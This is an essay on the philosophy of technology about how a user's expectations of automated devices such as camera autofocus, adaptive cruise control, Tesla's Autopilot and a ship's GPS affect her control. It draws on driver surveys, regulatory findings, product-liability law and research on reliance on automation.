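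MacIntyre reports that in Houkes and Vermaas's later book, whether a use is proper depends on what a community accepts. On their account, prisoners who escape by using bedsheets as a rope are using them rationally but improperly. MacIntyre objects that this is an arbitrary way to judge how people use things, since using a ladder or a front-door key would presumably become improper too once a prisoner used it to escape.

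For a theory of control, the predictive sense of an expectation matters more than the normative sense, because the fact that a camera ought to focus doesn't make it focus. But the normative sense helps explain why a photographer who never questions his autofocus isn't careless. Nickel points out that nobody can check most of the technology they use, so people are entitled to rely on it by default unless they have specific reasons for doubt. That seems right about blame, but the same default covers the owner of the camera with the displaced sensor, so it can't be what extends a person's control.

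### Whether the user has to know

Gentry considers the objection that mere expectation is too weak a requirement, and that the user must know what the device can do. He finds this suggestion in Dennett's discussion of a remote-controlled plane. Dennett says the pilot can control the plane's height, speed, turning, diving and banking only once she has discovered what it can do and how her joystick movements affect it. As Gentry notes, Dennett doesn't use the word "know" here, though it's natural to read him as requiring knowledge.

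Suppose the pilot wants the plane to do a barrel roll. Gentry asks whether she needs to know that it can do one, and whether she needs to know how it does so. He thinks the second question is easy. She needs to know which joystick movements produce a roll, but not what those movements do to the mechanisms inside the plane. Likewise, a photographer can take sharp pictures without having heard of phase detection.

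Gentry finds it harder to say whether she must know that the plane can roll, but concludes that she need not. He grants that knowing would presumably make a perfect match between goal and outcome more likely. But the device does only part of the task, so someone who knows that the autofocus will work can still spoil the picture in another way. Control also doesn't require a perfect match. Slightly soft photos of the runners are a near miss, and near misses count on Shepherd's account. Gentry concedes in a footnote that knowing would be better than expecting for someone who cares only about complete success.

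The objection was that the user must know what the device *can* do, but Gentry's reply is mostly about knowing what it *will* do. A pilot can know that her plane can roll without knowing that it will complete the next roll. Near misses don't refute the claim that she must know what the plane can do.

The argument also concerns a single outcome. It shows that someone could get a good match between goal and result without knowledge, but Frankie got a perfect match with his eyes shut. On Shepherd's account, control depends on how the person would do across many circumstances. The man with the borrowed camera would take as many sharp photos as someone who knows the camera well if only the light and the runners changed. But he would do badly with different cameras, because he would trust any camera with a red strap, including ones without autofocus, and focus by hand with any other. In Shepherd's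 terms, his guess gives him narrow control but not much wide control.

A person can also easily lose confidence in a guess. Nickel borrows this point from Plato's *Meno*, where a traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa gets there as well as one who has reasons for it, but a belief without good reasons is not tied down and so is easily lost. In Nickel's example, someone trusts a social networking site with her private details only because her friends have had no trouble with it. Then one friend accidentally makes his own details public and blames the software. She may stop trusting the site, although it is as safe as before. She might have hesitated if she had also known that an independent body checks its privacy standards. The man with the red strap is in a similar position when he gets his first blurred photo. One photo is weak evidence about the camera, but he has no other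 evidence to weigh against it.

Evidence makes a person's control wider and steadier, but this doesn't show that she needs knowledge, since a well-supported true belief might do just as much. Shepherd concludes in *The Shape of Agency* that knowledge is often important to skill but not essential. Carter and Shepherd (2023) discuss the broader debate about whether knowledge is what makes a controlled action non-accidental in *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control*.

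*Intentional action, knowledge, and cognitive extension* (Carter and Andrada 2024) discusses two principles that link knowledge to intentional action. The first, from Elizabeth Anscombe, is that, necessarily, anyone who is doing something intentionally knows that she is doing it. If so, the man with the red strap may not be taking sharp photos intentionally, because he doesn't know that the camera is focusing. Looking for the green dot in the viewfinder wouldn't help, because philosophers generally take Anscombe's principle to concern knowledge that does not rest on observation.

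Carter and Andrada don't commit to Anscombe's principle, and they note that a tradition going back to Donald Davidson challenges it. They also use an example from Sarah Paul to show that the principle can't require a belief the person is always thinking about. A man drives home out of habit, turning and signalling for good reasons, but he may have no belief that he is doing these things. Carter and Andrada suggest that defenders of the principle should allow beliefs stored in memory. Gentry's condition needs the same allowance. Half an hour into her drive, Caroline is not thinking about her cruise control, and it would be absurd if it stopped extending her control whenever her mind wandered.

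According to the other principle, anyone who does something intentionally knows how to do it. Gentry can't easily dismiss it, since he has already said that the pilot needs to know how to make the plane roll. Carter and Andrada support it with an example of Katherine Hawley's. Susie likes to annoy Joe and thinks that her smoking annoys him. In fact, he dislikes the way she taps her cigarette box, which she does whenever she smokes. She succeeds every time, but she doesn't know how to annoy him, and at most she annoys him reliably by accident.

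A photographer could be in Susie's position. Suppose his camera starts to focus when he presses a button on the back, and he always squeezes this button without noticing when he holds his breath to steady himself. He thinks holding his breath makes the pictures sharp. His success rate over an afternoon is excellent, but if he changes his grip, the photos will blur and he won't know why. Gentry's test gives the right answer here because he has no expectations about the autofocus.

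Philosophers disagree about what knowing how is, and Gentry's position depends on the answer. Intellectualists hold that to know how to do something is to know, of some way of doing it, that it is a way to do it. On this view, a pilot who knows how to make the plane roll knows that a certain joystick movement is a way to make it roll, so she surely knows that the plane can roll. Gentry then can't say that the pilot needs to know how to make the plane roll but doesn't need to know that it can. Anti-intellectualists, who follow Gilbert Ryle, identify knowing how with a disposition. Carter and Andrada think the most plausible version identifies it with a disposition to succeed across a suitably broad range of circumstances when one tries. This is close to Shepherd's measure of control, and it allows Gentry to make both claims.

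Another of Carter and Andrada's comparisons fits the anti-intellectualist view quite well. Charles and Neil are both colour-blind decorators. Charles picks colours at random for a museum and happens to choose well. Neil, whom they base on the artist Neil Harbisson, perceives colours as sounds through a device attached to his skull and is a master at combining colours. Carter and Andrada say that Charles doesn't know how to coordinate colours but argue that Neil does. They explain the difference by Neil's skill with the device, not by his beliefs about it.

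### A driver who expects nothing

In all these cases the person at least has the device, or its results, in mind. In an invented case, a driver has never heard of electronic stability control, a system that detects when a car starts to skid away from the direction the driver is steering and brakes individual wheels to bring it back. She takes a wet bend a little too fast, the car begins to slide, and the system brakes one wheel. She stays in her lane and drives on, thinking that she must have good tyres.

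The driver has no expectations about the stability control, so on a strict reading of Gentry's condition, her control does not extend to it. His remarks about satellite navigation support the same conclusion. Gentry says that if his GPS modifies his plan when he didn't expect it to, he and the GPS are not functionally integrated. Similarly, if his motor control unexpectedly overrode his plan, he certainly wouldn't be in control of the resulting action. But the GPS changes the route, whereas the stability control kept the car on the path the driver was already steering.

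By Shepherd's measure, she has gained control of the car, because over many wet bends she stays in her lane more often with the system than without it. Her ignorance doesn't change how often she does so.

Gentry might answer that she does have an expectation, because she expects the car to go where she steers it. The system helps to produce that output, and the output serves her goal. But this makes the condition very easy to meet, because nearly everyone who uses a machine expects the whole thing to work, and that expectation would cover every hidden component. It would even cover the truck, if we described Caroline as expecting only that her car would help her get to her parents' house safely.

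He could instead say that the driver's control has not extended, and that her car is simply easier to control, as it would be with better tyres. This is more plausible, but one could say the same of a beginner who has only ever used one camera and assumes that all cameras take sharp pictures. It would be odd if reading the manual changed his autofocus from a feature of the thing he controls into part of the system that does the controlling. Gentry's comparison with the body also suggests that awareness isn't needed. People keep their balance with the help of reflexes they have never heard of, and they don't gain control over walking by learning about them.

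I think a device can add to someone's success without her expecting anything of it. Expectations matter when they affect what she does. The stability control comes on by itself, so this driver's beliefs about it rarely affect what she does. They would if she found a switch that turned it off, or if she learned what it did and began to take bends faster. The photographer has to choose between autofocus and manual focus for every shot, so his expectations matter all the time.

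### Expectations and degrees of control

An example with invented figures illustrates how much conditions matter. Suppose a photographer works in ordinary conditions 80 per cent of the time and in difficult conditions, such as dusk, the other 20 per cent. The autofocus succeeds in 99 per cent of ordinary shots but only 20 per cent of difficult ones. When he focuses by hand, he succeeds in 90 per cent of ordinary shots and 80 per cent of difficult ones.

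| When he relies on the autofocus | Calculation | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| Only in ordinary conditions | 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.80 | 95% |
| Always | 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.20 | 83% |
| Never | 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.80 | 88% |

The camera and the photographer's skill are the same in every row, and only his pattern of reliance differs. If he expects the autofocus to work everywhere, he over-relies on it by using it where he would do better himself, and he ends up with fewer sharp photos than if he had never switched it on. If he expects too little of it and always focuses by hand, which researchers call disuse, he loses seven percentage points compared with the best pattern. Gentry's test doesn't cover disuse, because a person who expects too little isn't expecting anything that the device can't do.

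In intermediate cases, he always relies on the autofocus in ordinary conditions but recognises only some difficult conditions in time to switch to manual focus. If he recognises half of them, his success rate is about 89 per cent, slightly better than if he never used the autofocus. If he recognises 40 per cent, the two rates are equal. Each further difficult shot he recognises improves his chances a little, and his expectation does not suddenly become good enough at any point.

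How good the expectation is also depends on where the photographer works. If only 10 per cent of his shots were in difficult conditions, always relying on the autofocus would give him 91 per cent, and never relying on it would give him 89. Always relying on it becomes the worse policy once difficult conditions make up more than about 13 per cent of his work. The same belief about the same camera could therefore help a studio photographer and harm a wildlife photographer.

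These figures are based on the assumptions that switching takes him no time or effort, that his manual skill doesn't decline when he isn't using it, and that all blurred photos matter equally. If the difficult shots were the ones his clients paid for, always relying on the autofocus would look much worse. Caroline would also have to count the attention she saves by not watching her speed. Even with these factors included, the differences would still be a matter of degree rather than a simple pass or fail.

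Gentry's condition, however, is pass or fail. A photographer who always relies on the autofocus and one who relies on it only in ordinary conditions both pass, because both expect the camera to focus, which it can do and which serves their goal. Yet the first succeeds 83 per cent of the time and the second 95. Gentry could reply that he is offering only minimal benchmarks and that Shepherd's measure covers differences of degree. That is a fair defence, but it means that his condition excludes the man who wants to burn his enemies and is little help with most of the mistakes people actually make.

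He could instead apply the test to each set of conditions separately, so that the expectation passes by day and fails at dusk. He would then have to say how often a device must succeed before it "can" produce an output. At dusk this camera focuses one time in five, which shows that it can focus in that light, but a photographer who focuses by hand would get four times as many sharp pictures.

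## Expectations learned from advertising, instructions and other people

A person unpacking his first camera already expects it to focus, and he can't have learned this from using it. According to Gentry, expectations of devices can be "culturally or socially nurtured" or come from a person's own experience. He says that neither kind is always accurate, and he doesn't rank them. In one of his examples of a mistake, a man makes an error at his computer and blames the computer. People can also be wrong about devices they have never used.

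The people who shape a user's expectations have different reasons to care what she believes. Marketing staff want her to buy the device. The manual's writer wants her to use it safely and wants proof, in case she doesn't, that the company warned her. A film-maker wants a good story, and a sister with a new car may just be pleased with it. The manual's writer has the most at stake in whether the user's beliefs are true, but even he may prefer her to expect too little of the device.

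### What drivers infer from a name

Much of the evidence about names concerns driver-assistance systems that steer the car and control its speed at the same time. Engineers class these as Level 2 on a scale of automation from 0 to 5, which means the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reports a 2018 telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,005 American drivers. He asked drivers which activities they thought were safe while a Level 2 system was on. Each driver answered for two names chosen at random from five: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Traffic Jam Assist, used by both Audi and Acura. The interviewers gave only the names, without the car brands or any description of what the systems did.

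The share of drivers who thought an activity would be safe was highest for Autopilot in every case. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which published the survey, reports in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) that 48 per cent of the drivers asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent or fewer for the other system names. Six per cent thought they could take a nap, compared with 3 per cent for the others.

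Because Teoh assigned the names at random, differences between the drivers are unlikely to explain the gap. It is less clear how much of the gap comes from the word "Autopilot" itself. The product was famous by 2018, and some drivers must have recognised the name as Tesla's and remembered what they had heard about the cars. Their expectations would still have come from other people, but renaming the system might not change them.

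Drivers could also be wrong about systems with modest names. As many as a third thought it was safe to let go of the wheel with one of these systems. Cadillac's Super Cruise, which was in this group, was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers who took their hands off the wheel. It used a camera to check that they were looking ahead. The Cadillac was therefore the car whose designers came closest to intending hands-free driving, yet drivers were more likely to expect it from the Tesla.

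The survey measured what people believed, and few of them had ever driven a car with such a system. The largest body of evidence on what drivers do on the road comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, which closed an investigation of Autopilot covering about two million Teslas on 25 April 2024. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) reports that investigators reviewed 956 crashes and excluded 489, for example because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

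NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a permissive system with weak checks on the driver's attention, resulting in a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports on 109 frontal crashes for which investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of them, an attentive driver would have seen it at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those 59, at least ten seconds before. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

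These drivers had met Tesla's own requirements for staying engaged. Their late braking is consistent with believing that the car would stop by itself, but also with looking away despite knowing that it might not. NHTSA had good evidence of what drivers did, but it had to infer what they expected.

NHTSA criticised the name "Autopilot", which in its view suggests that the driver is not in control. Rival manufacturers tend to use words such as "assist", "sense" or "team". But NHTSA also criticised the design. Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering, and then switched its own steering off. The other systems that investigators tested paused when the driver steered, and then resumed. Whatever the system was called, a Tesla owner could learn from this resistance that drivers were not supposed to help with the steering, so the crash data cannot isolate the effect of the name.

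NHTSA also could not rely on a comparison of crash rates, because the automatic reports Tesla received were mostly of crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar equipment. Airbags deployed in only 18 per cent of the crashes that US police reported in 2021.

Drivers who crashed after cancelling the steering by accident made a different mistake. The cruise control stayed on, so a driver could easily think the whole system was still working. In 43 of the 55 such cases that investigators examined most closely, the car crashed within five seconds of the steering cutting out. A driver might have been right about everything Autopilot could do and wrong only about whether it was steering at that moment. She would then pass Gentry's test, which is whether the device can produce the expected output.

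### Correcting an advertisement

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car manufacturers and dealers, filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023 over the wording of its marketing. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla had been using the labels "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since May 2021. Its website also described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV said the cars could not drive themselves then and still can't.

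After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found the marketing misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV adopted the findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty, giving Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot". On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced, in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), that Tesla had stopped using the word in its California marketing and would keep its licences. Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It also discontinued the Autopilot product itself in the US and Canada, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Complied With California Regulators Then Sued Them Anyway* (2026).

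Tesla sued the DMV on 13 February 2026 to overturn the finding, and there seems to have been no ruling by October. According to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla says that the DMV produced no evidence that any Californian was confused, and that nobody can buy or use the systems without receiving repeated warnings that the systems need supervision. Finviz quotes Tesla's lawyers as saying that the DMV called no consumers as witnesses and relied almost entirely on one law professor.

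Tesla has a point, since a statement can be misleading even if nobody has yet believed it. Teoh's survey only partly fills this gap, because it covered the name "Autopilot" but not "Full Self-Driving", and its respondents had not just read Tesla's warnings.

The argument about warnings is weaker, because a person can see a warning without believing it. The buyer also has two conflicting messages from the same company. On Houkes and Vermaas's theory, a user can justify her belief about a device by citing its designer's testimony, so a Tesla buyer could have cited the website for one belief and the manual for the opposite one. If she had read both, she should have believed the manual, since a company has little to gain from understating what its product can do there. If she had read only the website, she would have had some evidence for a false belief.

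The correction was also slow, with the DMV's announcement coming almost five years after the first advertisements in the case. Changing the marketing does not inform existing owners that they were wrong.

### How long a false expectation lasts

People correct some false expectations once they start using the device. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) tested this in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use of Automation*. Participants did two tasks at once with the help of an automated aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. The researchers told some of them that the aid was 90 per cent reliable, some 75 per cent and some 60 per cent. One experiment lasted two days and another four.

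At the start, people believed what they had heard about the aid's reliability, whether that was 90 per cent or 60 per cent. Both figures were wrong by 15 points, as the true figure was 75 per cent. After the first day, the estimates of those who had heard 90 per cent no longer differed from the true figure, but those who had heard 60 per cent went on underestimating the aid until the end of the experiment, even after four days of use. This may be because people notice an aid's mistakes more readily than its successes, which would soon correct an overestimate but keep reinforcing an underestimate.

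However, the false information had little effect on how much people used the aid. A person may think poorly of a device and still rely on it as much as others do, perhaps because she is busy with something else. This fits poorly with Gentry's theory, which closely ties what a person expects of a device to how she engages it.

The aid in the experiment was wrong one time in four, so anyone who expected too much of it found out quickly. This doesn't show that exaggerated claims about cars are harmless, because drivers may take much longer to discover the exaggeration. A driver-assistance system may work for thousands of miles before a situation comes up that it can't handle, and the driver's first evidence that she expected too much could be a crash.

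Fiction is harder to correct than an advertisement because it usually isn't about a specific device. In *Great Expectations?*, Horstmann and Krämer (2019) interviewed a small group of people and then surveyed several hundred more online about social robots, which people can talk to or otherwise interact with. They asked about encounters with robots in real life and in the media. People with more experience of robots in the media tended to have higher expectations of what robots can do. Those who knew of fictional robots they saw as bad tended to be more afraid that real ones would become a threat.

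A survey taken at one time can't show how long these expectations last or that films caused them, since people who already think highly of robots may watch more films about them. But if films do have an effect, nobody is responsible for correcting the expectations they create. A regulator may hold a carmaker accountable for overstating what its cars can do, but no regulator will ask a studio to correct a film in which a car drives itself.

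### Failures that no single user would see

Other people can also warn a user about failures she would probably never experience herself. Suppose, using invented figures, that a driver-assistance system fails dangerously once in every million miles on average, and each driver uses it for 10,000 miles a year. Each driver would then encounter a dangerous failure once every 100 years on average.

| Whose experience counts | Miles with the system on | Dangerous failures |
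|---|---|---|
| One driver over ten years | 100,000 | 10% chance of at least one |
| Ten friends over ten years | 1 million | 63% chance of at least one |
| Two million drivers over one year | 20 billion | About 20,000 |

The calculation assumes that failures occur independently and that everyone drives on similar roads. Even so, a driver who has driven for ten years without trouble has learned very little about a failure this rare. Asking her friends helps, but there is still a 37 per cent chance that none of them has seen one. A regulator who heard about only one failure in a hundred would have about 200 cases to study after a year.

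Friends have no product to sell, though they may want to justify what they paid for one. Their advice can also be accurate and still mislead. If Caroline's sister correctly says that her own cruise control slows down for trucks, Caroline may assume that hers does too. The mistake goes uncorrected unless the two of them compare models or Caroline's car fails to slow down for a truck.

Accident investigators are in a better position to inform drivers because they have nothing to sell, can examine a car's data, and can compare cases involving drivers who never met. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the US, looked into four crashes of partially automated vehicles between May 2016 and March 2019. Three of the four were fatal, according to NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021).

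Pooling takes time, however, and somebody has to recognise the pattern. After a Tesla hit a tractor-trailer in May 2016, NHTSA opened its first investigation of Autopilot. It closed the investigation without identifying a defect trend, but said this was not a finding that no defect existed. Tesla did not recall the cars to improve the warnings until December 2023, after a second investigation had identified hundreds of relevant crashes. When NHTSA closed that investigation, it opened another to check whether the remedy worked.

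Drivers also need to learn the lessons of accidents, but few read accident reports. Most will hear these lessons, if at all, through a manual, a dashboard warning or a short briefing from a dealer. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in 2019 that Tesla's manual clearly described the steering function as "hands-on", but that the message plainly had not reached everybody.

Training can do more than a manual, but a second study that IIHS described alongside the survey of names suggests that a short briefing has limits. Eighty volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's position in a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class and said whether its adaptive cruise control and lane centring were working. Adaptive cruise control keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, and lane centring steers to keep the car in its lane. Half of the volunteers first had a brief introduction to the dashboard icons.

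Almost everyone could tell when the car had detected a vehicle ahead. Most people without training had trouble recognising when lane centring had stopped, but many of those with training could do so. Even trained volunteers often couldn't explain why it had stopped, and a driver who doesn't know why can't easily predict when it will stop again. Training made no real difference when a vehicle ahead was still too far away for the car to detect, a situation much like the one with Caroline's truck. Most people in both groups struggled to understand what was happening.

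More warnings may also give people false expectations. In Barg-Walkow and Rogers's experiment, participants who expected too little of the aid held on to their false belief for longer than those who expected too much. A manual that lists every conceivable failure, partly to protect the company in court, may therefore leave some readers with an expectation that is too low and that ordinary use does not correct. The participants with low expectations still used the aid about as much as anyone else, which is somewhat reassuring. But the aid was part of their task in the laboratory, whereas a driver who distrusts her lane centring can leave it off.

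### The safety a person is entitled to expect

Courts sometimes need to know what a person believed and where the belief came from. CarComplaints' *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Fatal Crash Into Fire Truck* describes a case about a driver killed when his Model S hit a fire truck parked across a California highway at about four in the morning. He had switched on Autopilot about 12 minutes earlier. According to the lawsuit, he believed that the car "would drive itself" and that he no longer needed to. Tesla replied that he had ignored the manual, repeated warnings from the car and the flashing lights of the emergency vehicles.

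The lawsuit cited remarks that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, made about Autopilot in 2016, although the driver's car was a 2014 model. The judge thought a jury could still find the remarks misleading. A driver could easily apply what he hears about a company's newest cars to the older one he owns. Tesla settled, so no jury decided what this driver had believed or why.

The problem grows when thousands of buyers sue together. A group of Californians alleged that Tesla misled them by saying its cars already had the hardware needed for full self-driving. That statement was on Tesla's website from October 2016 to August 2024. In August 2025 a judge allowed the buyers to sue as a class, partly because Tesla sells directly to the public and so most of them had probably seen the statement. A federal appeals court overturned that decision on 16 October 2026. Vadum (2026) reports in *Tesla Wins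 Round In FSD False-Ad Suit As Court Tosses Class Certification* that the court pointed out that people could buy the software without visiting the web page. The court did not decide whether the statement was misleading.

The court contrasted the web page with a product label, which every buyer has in front of her. A device's name is more like a label. Caroline can own a car for years without seeing an advertisement for it, but she will probably know what the maker calls the system she switches on. A misleading name can therefore create false expectations in almost every user, including people who borrowed the car or bought it second-hand.

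Under the EU's Directive 2024/2853 on product liability, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. Courts therefore don't have to establish what each buyer saw. They must consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presents the product, what its instructions say and how people can reasonably be expected to use it. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to do so.

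According to the directive's preamble, the standard is the safety that the public at large, not any particular person, is entitled to expect. Reasonably foreseeable use can include some misuse, such as mistakes made by a machine operator who loses concentration. Warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Tesla's argument that its users repeatedly received warnings would therefore not be decisive in a European court.

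Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and the rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after that date. A 1985 directive still covers older products, and it also refers to the safety that a person is entitled to expect.

This public standard can differ from what users actually expect. Suppose three drivers own the same model of car, whose cruise control can't detect stationary vehicles. Anna has read the manual and always brakes for them herself. Ben saw an advertisement and thinks the car will stop. Carl has never thought about it. On Gentry's test, Anna's expectation is reasonable, Ben's is not, and Carl has none to test. Under the directive, the verdict on the car is the same for all three, because it depends on what the public is entitled to expect. If the public is entitled to expect the car to stop, it is defective even though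 Anna never expected it to. Ben's belief alone does not make it defective.

The law also protects people who have no expectations of the device. One of the crashes in NHTSA's review, in North Carolina in March 2023, seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. The directive gives anyone injured by a defective product a right to compensation, so in Europe a victim like this could claim without having used the car or heard of Autopilot.

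Nickel thinks that trusting a device includes a sense of entitlement, which is not a right against anyone. Here the law turns something close to that entitlement into a right against the manufacturer. But the entitlement is still a standard for what the car ought to do, and having it does not help Ben stop the car.

Under this standard, courts consider how a maker presents its product, so a company that promises more can raise the level of safety that the public is entitled to expect. The same cruise control could therefore be defective if its maker advertises it boldly but not if its maker describes it modestly. This gives marketing staff a reason to be accurate. But the advertising does not change which vehicles the device detects, so a driver who expected it to stop for a parked truck would be wrong in either case.

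## Expectations learned from using the device

Someone who has driven the same car for a year knows things about it that she could not have learned from an advertisement. Her evidence comes from the device she relies on, and nobody selected that evidence to persuade her. But it is a small sample, which limits what she can conclude from it.

### What a run of successes shows

Suppose Caroline's sister has used the adaptive cruise control in her car on 300 trips, and it has slowed down for traffic every time it should have. If each trip has the same chance p of a failure, regardless of what happened on the others, the chance of 300 trips without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1 per cent, this is about 5 per cent. A higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely, so statisticians call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate.

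More generally, after n uses without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 0.05 when n times p is about 3.

| Uses without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 3 million | About one in a million |

From her 300 trips alone, she cannot rule out a failure rate just under 1 per cent, which would mean about seven failures a year at two trips a day. The 1 per cent limit is not an estimate of how often the system fails. The system may be far more reliable, and she may have other reasons to think so.

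If the system had failed once in those 300 trips, the upper limit would be only about 1.6 per cent instead of 1. The count alone wouldn't justify a driver losing all trust in the system, but she might have good reason to if the failure also showed her what kind of situation it can't handle.

Failures tend to cluster in particular situations. Suppose the system never detects a vehicle parked across the lane, and she meets such a vehicle on one trip in 1,000. The chance that she hasn't met one in 300 trips is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74 per cent, so she will probably see no failures of this kind in that time, even though the system fails every time this hazard comes up. She would need about 3,000 trips, or four years of driving, to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting one.

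All of this assumes that future trips will resemble past ones. If she made all 300 in dry weather on her way to work, they are evidence about driving to work in dry weather. Using the device can itself make the assumption less safe, because after five months without trouble she may start to switch it on at night or in heavy rain, where she has the least evidence of how it performs.

The calculation also counts a trip as a success only if she would have noticed a failure. Drivers would usually notice if cruise control failed, but users of some other devices might not notice a failure.

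### Reading about a rare event and living with it

Few people do this arithmetic, and psychologists have studied what they do instead. In Hertwig, Barron and colleagues' *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), 100 students in Haifa chose between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds, while the other half saw two buttons on a screen. Each press showed a random result from that button's gamble, and these students could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money.

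One pair of options resembles the choice between checking a device and leaving it alone. The students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. It was the choice of 36 per cent of the students who had read the odds, compared with 72 per cent of those who had learned about it by pressing the buttons.

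The main reason seems to be that they stopped pressing too soon. The median student pressed 15 times in all, about seven times for each button. In this problem, 12 of the 25 students saw the big loss less often than expected from its true odds, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, only six took the gamble.

Small samples tend to underrepresent rare events. Hertwig and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble in which some result has a 10 per cent chance. The average person should see that result twice. Of the 1,000, 285 see it exactly twice, 392 see it once or never, and 323 see it three times or more. Recent draws also influenced students' choices more than early ones did, and a rare event is unlikely to have happened recently. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75 per cent of the final choices, compared with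 59 per cent for the first half.

Fox and Hadar questioned in 2006 whether the result needed a psychological explanation, arguing that the students were simply unlucky in what they saw. Barron and Ursino describe and dispute this argument in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013). In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They found that small samples were the largest cause of the difference between the two kinds of choice, but that some difference remained after they had removed nearly all of the effect of sampling. They also found signs that people weigh probabilities differently in the two cases when one option is risky and the other safe.

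The dispute matters for devices because the two explanations call for different remedies. If drivers neglect a rare failure only because they haven't seen it, telling them the true rate should be enough. If experience also changes how much weight they give the failure, a driver could know that her car can fail to detect parked vehicles and still act as though it always detects them after an uneventful year.

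Hertwig and colleagues illustrate this with vaccines. Parents may read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccination. The family doctor knows the same figure but has probably never seen such a seizure, and may find the risk less alarming. Similarly, the warnings in a car's manual may alarm a driver who has just read them more than they would after five years of driving the car without seeing the problems they describe.

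But the experiments differ from driving. Their "rare" events had chances of up to 20 per cent, and losing 32 points cost a student 64 cents. Device failures are usually much rarer, which makes small samples even more misleading. They can also do much more harm, and drivers may take that into account more than the students had reason to.

### Learning the limits of adaptive cruise control

Drivers correct some false beliefs about a device by using it. Beggiato and Krems (2013) tested this in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control* by giving 51 people, split into three groups, different descriptions of the system. One description was realistic and covered every potential failure, another was idealised and mentioned none, and the third was wrong. The researchers then tracked the drivers' beliefs about the system and their trust in it as they gained experience.

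*Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, which discusses the results, reports that drivers' incorrect and incomplete ideas both became more realistic with use. But the more drivers had to revise their ideas, the less they trusted and accepted the system. Those given the idealised description trusted it somewhat more at first, but their trust fell steadily as they encountered limits they had not been told about. The paper concludes that trial and error is not enough without accompanying information.

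These errors, like the overestimates that Barg-Walkow and Rogers's participants soon corrected, concerned things that came up while people were using the device. A driver who wrongly believes that her car ignores motorcycles will find out when she follows one. But if she wrongly believes that it stops for a vehicle parked across the lane, she may keep that belief for years because she never encounters one.

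Experienced drivers may therefore still be wrong about a system's limits. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) put 26 people, some of them regular users of the system, into a situation in which it failed. People drove worse with the system, and users' reactions depended on their understanding of it but not on how much they trusted it. A sample this small is only weak evidence that trust makes no difference, but the result suggests that a driver's specific beliefs about what her car will do deserve more attention than her general confidence in it.

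### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The Royal Majesty, a cruise ship with 1,509 people on board, left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. At 10.25 the next evening it ran aground about ten miles east of Nantucket, in clear weather and calm seas. It was 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to the ship's GPS antenna cable. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable had separated at its connection, and the receiver stopped getting reliable positions from satellites. The cruise line had configured the receiver to switch to dead reckoning when this happened, which estimates a position from the ship's speed and heading without allowing for wind or current. The autopilot treated these estimates as satellite positions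 and steered by them. An easterly wind pushed the ship sideways at an average of about half a knot for the rest of the voyage.

The officers had seen the GPS lose its signal before, generally for a few minutes, and called it "chopping". By trial and error, they had learned which autopilot mode to select before silencing the alarm so that the map on the radar screen stayed usable.

| Sign of trouble | During chopping | On this voyage |
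|---|---|---|
| One-second chirp from the GPS receiver | Yes | Yes, but probably unheard |
| Small letters "SOL" and "DR" on the receiver | Yes | Yes, but nobody noticed them |
| Map jumping about on the radar screen | Yes | No |
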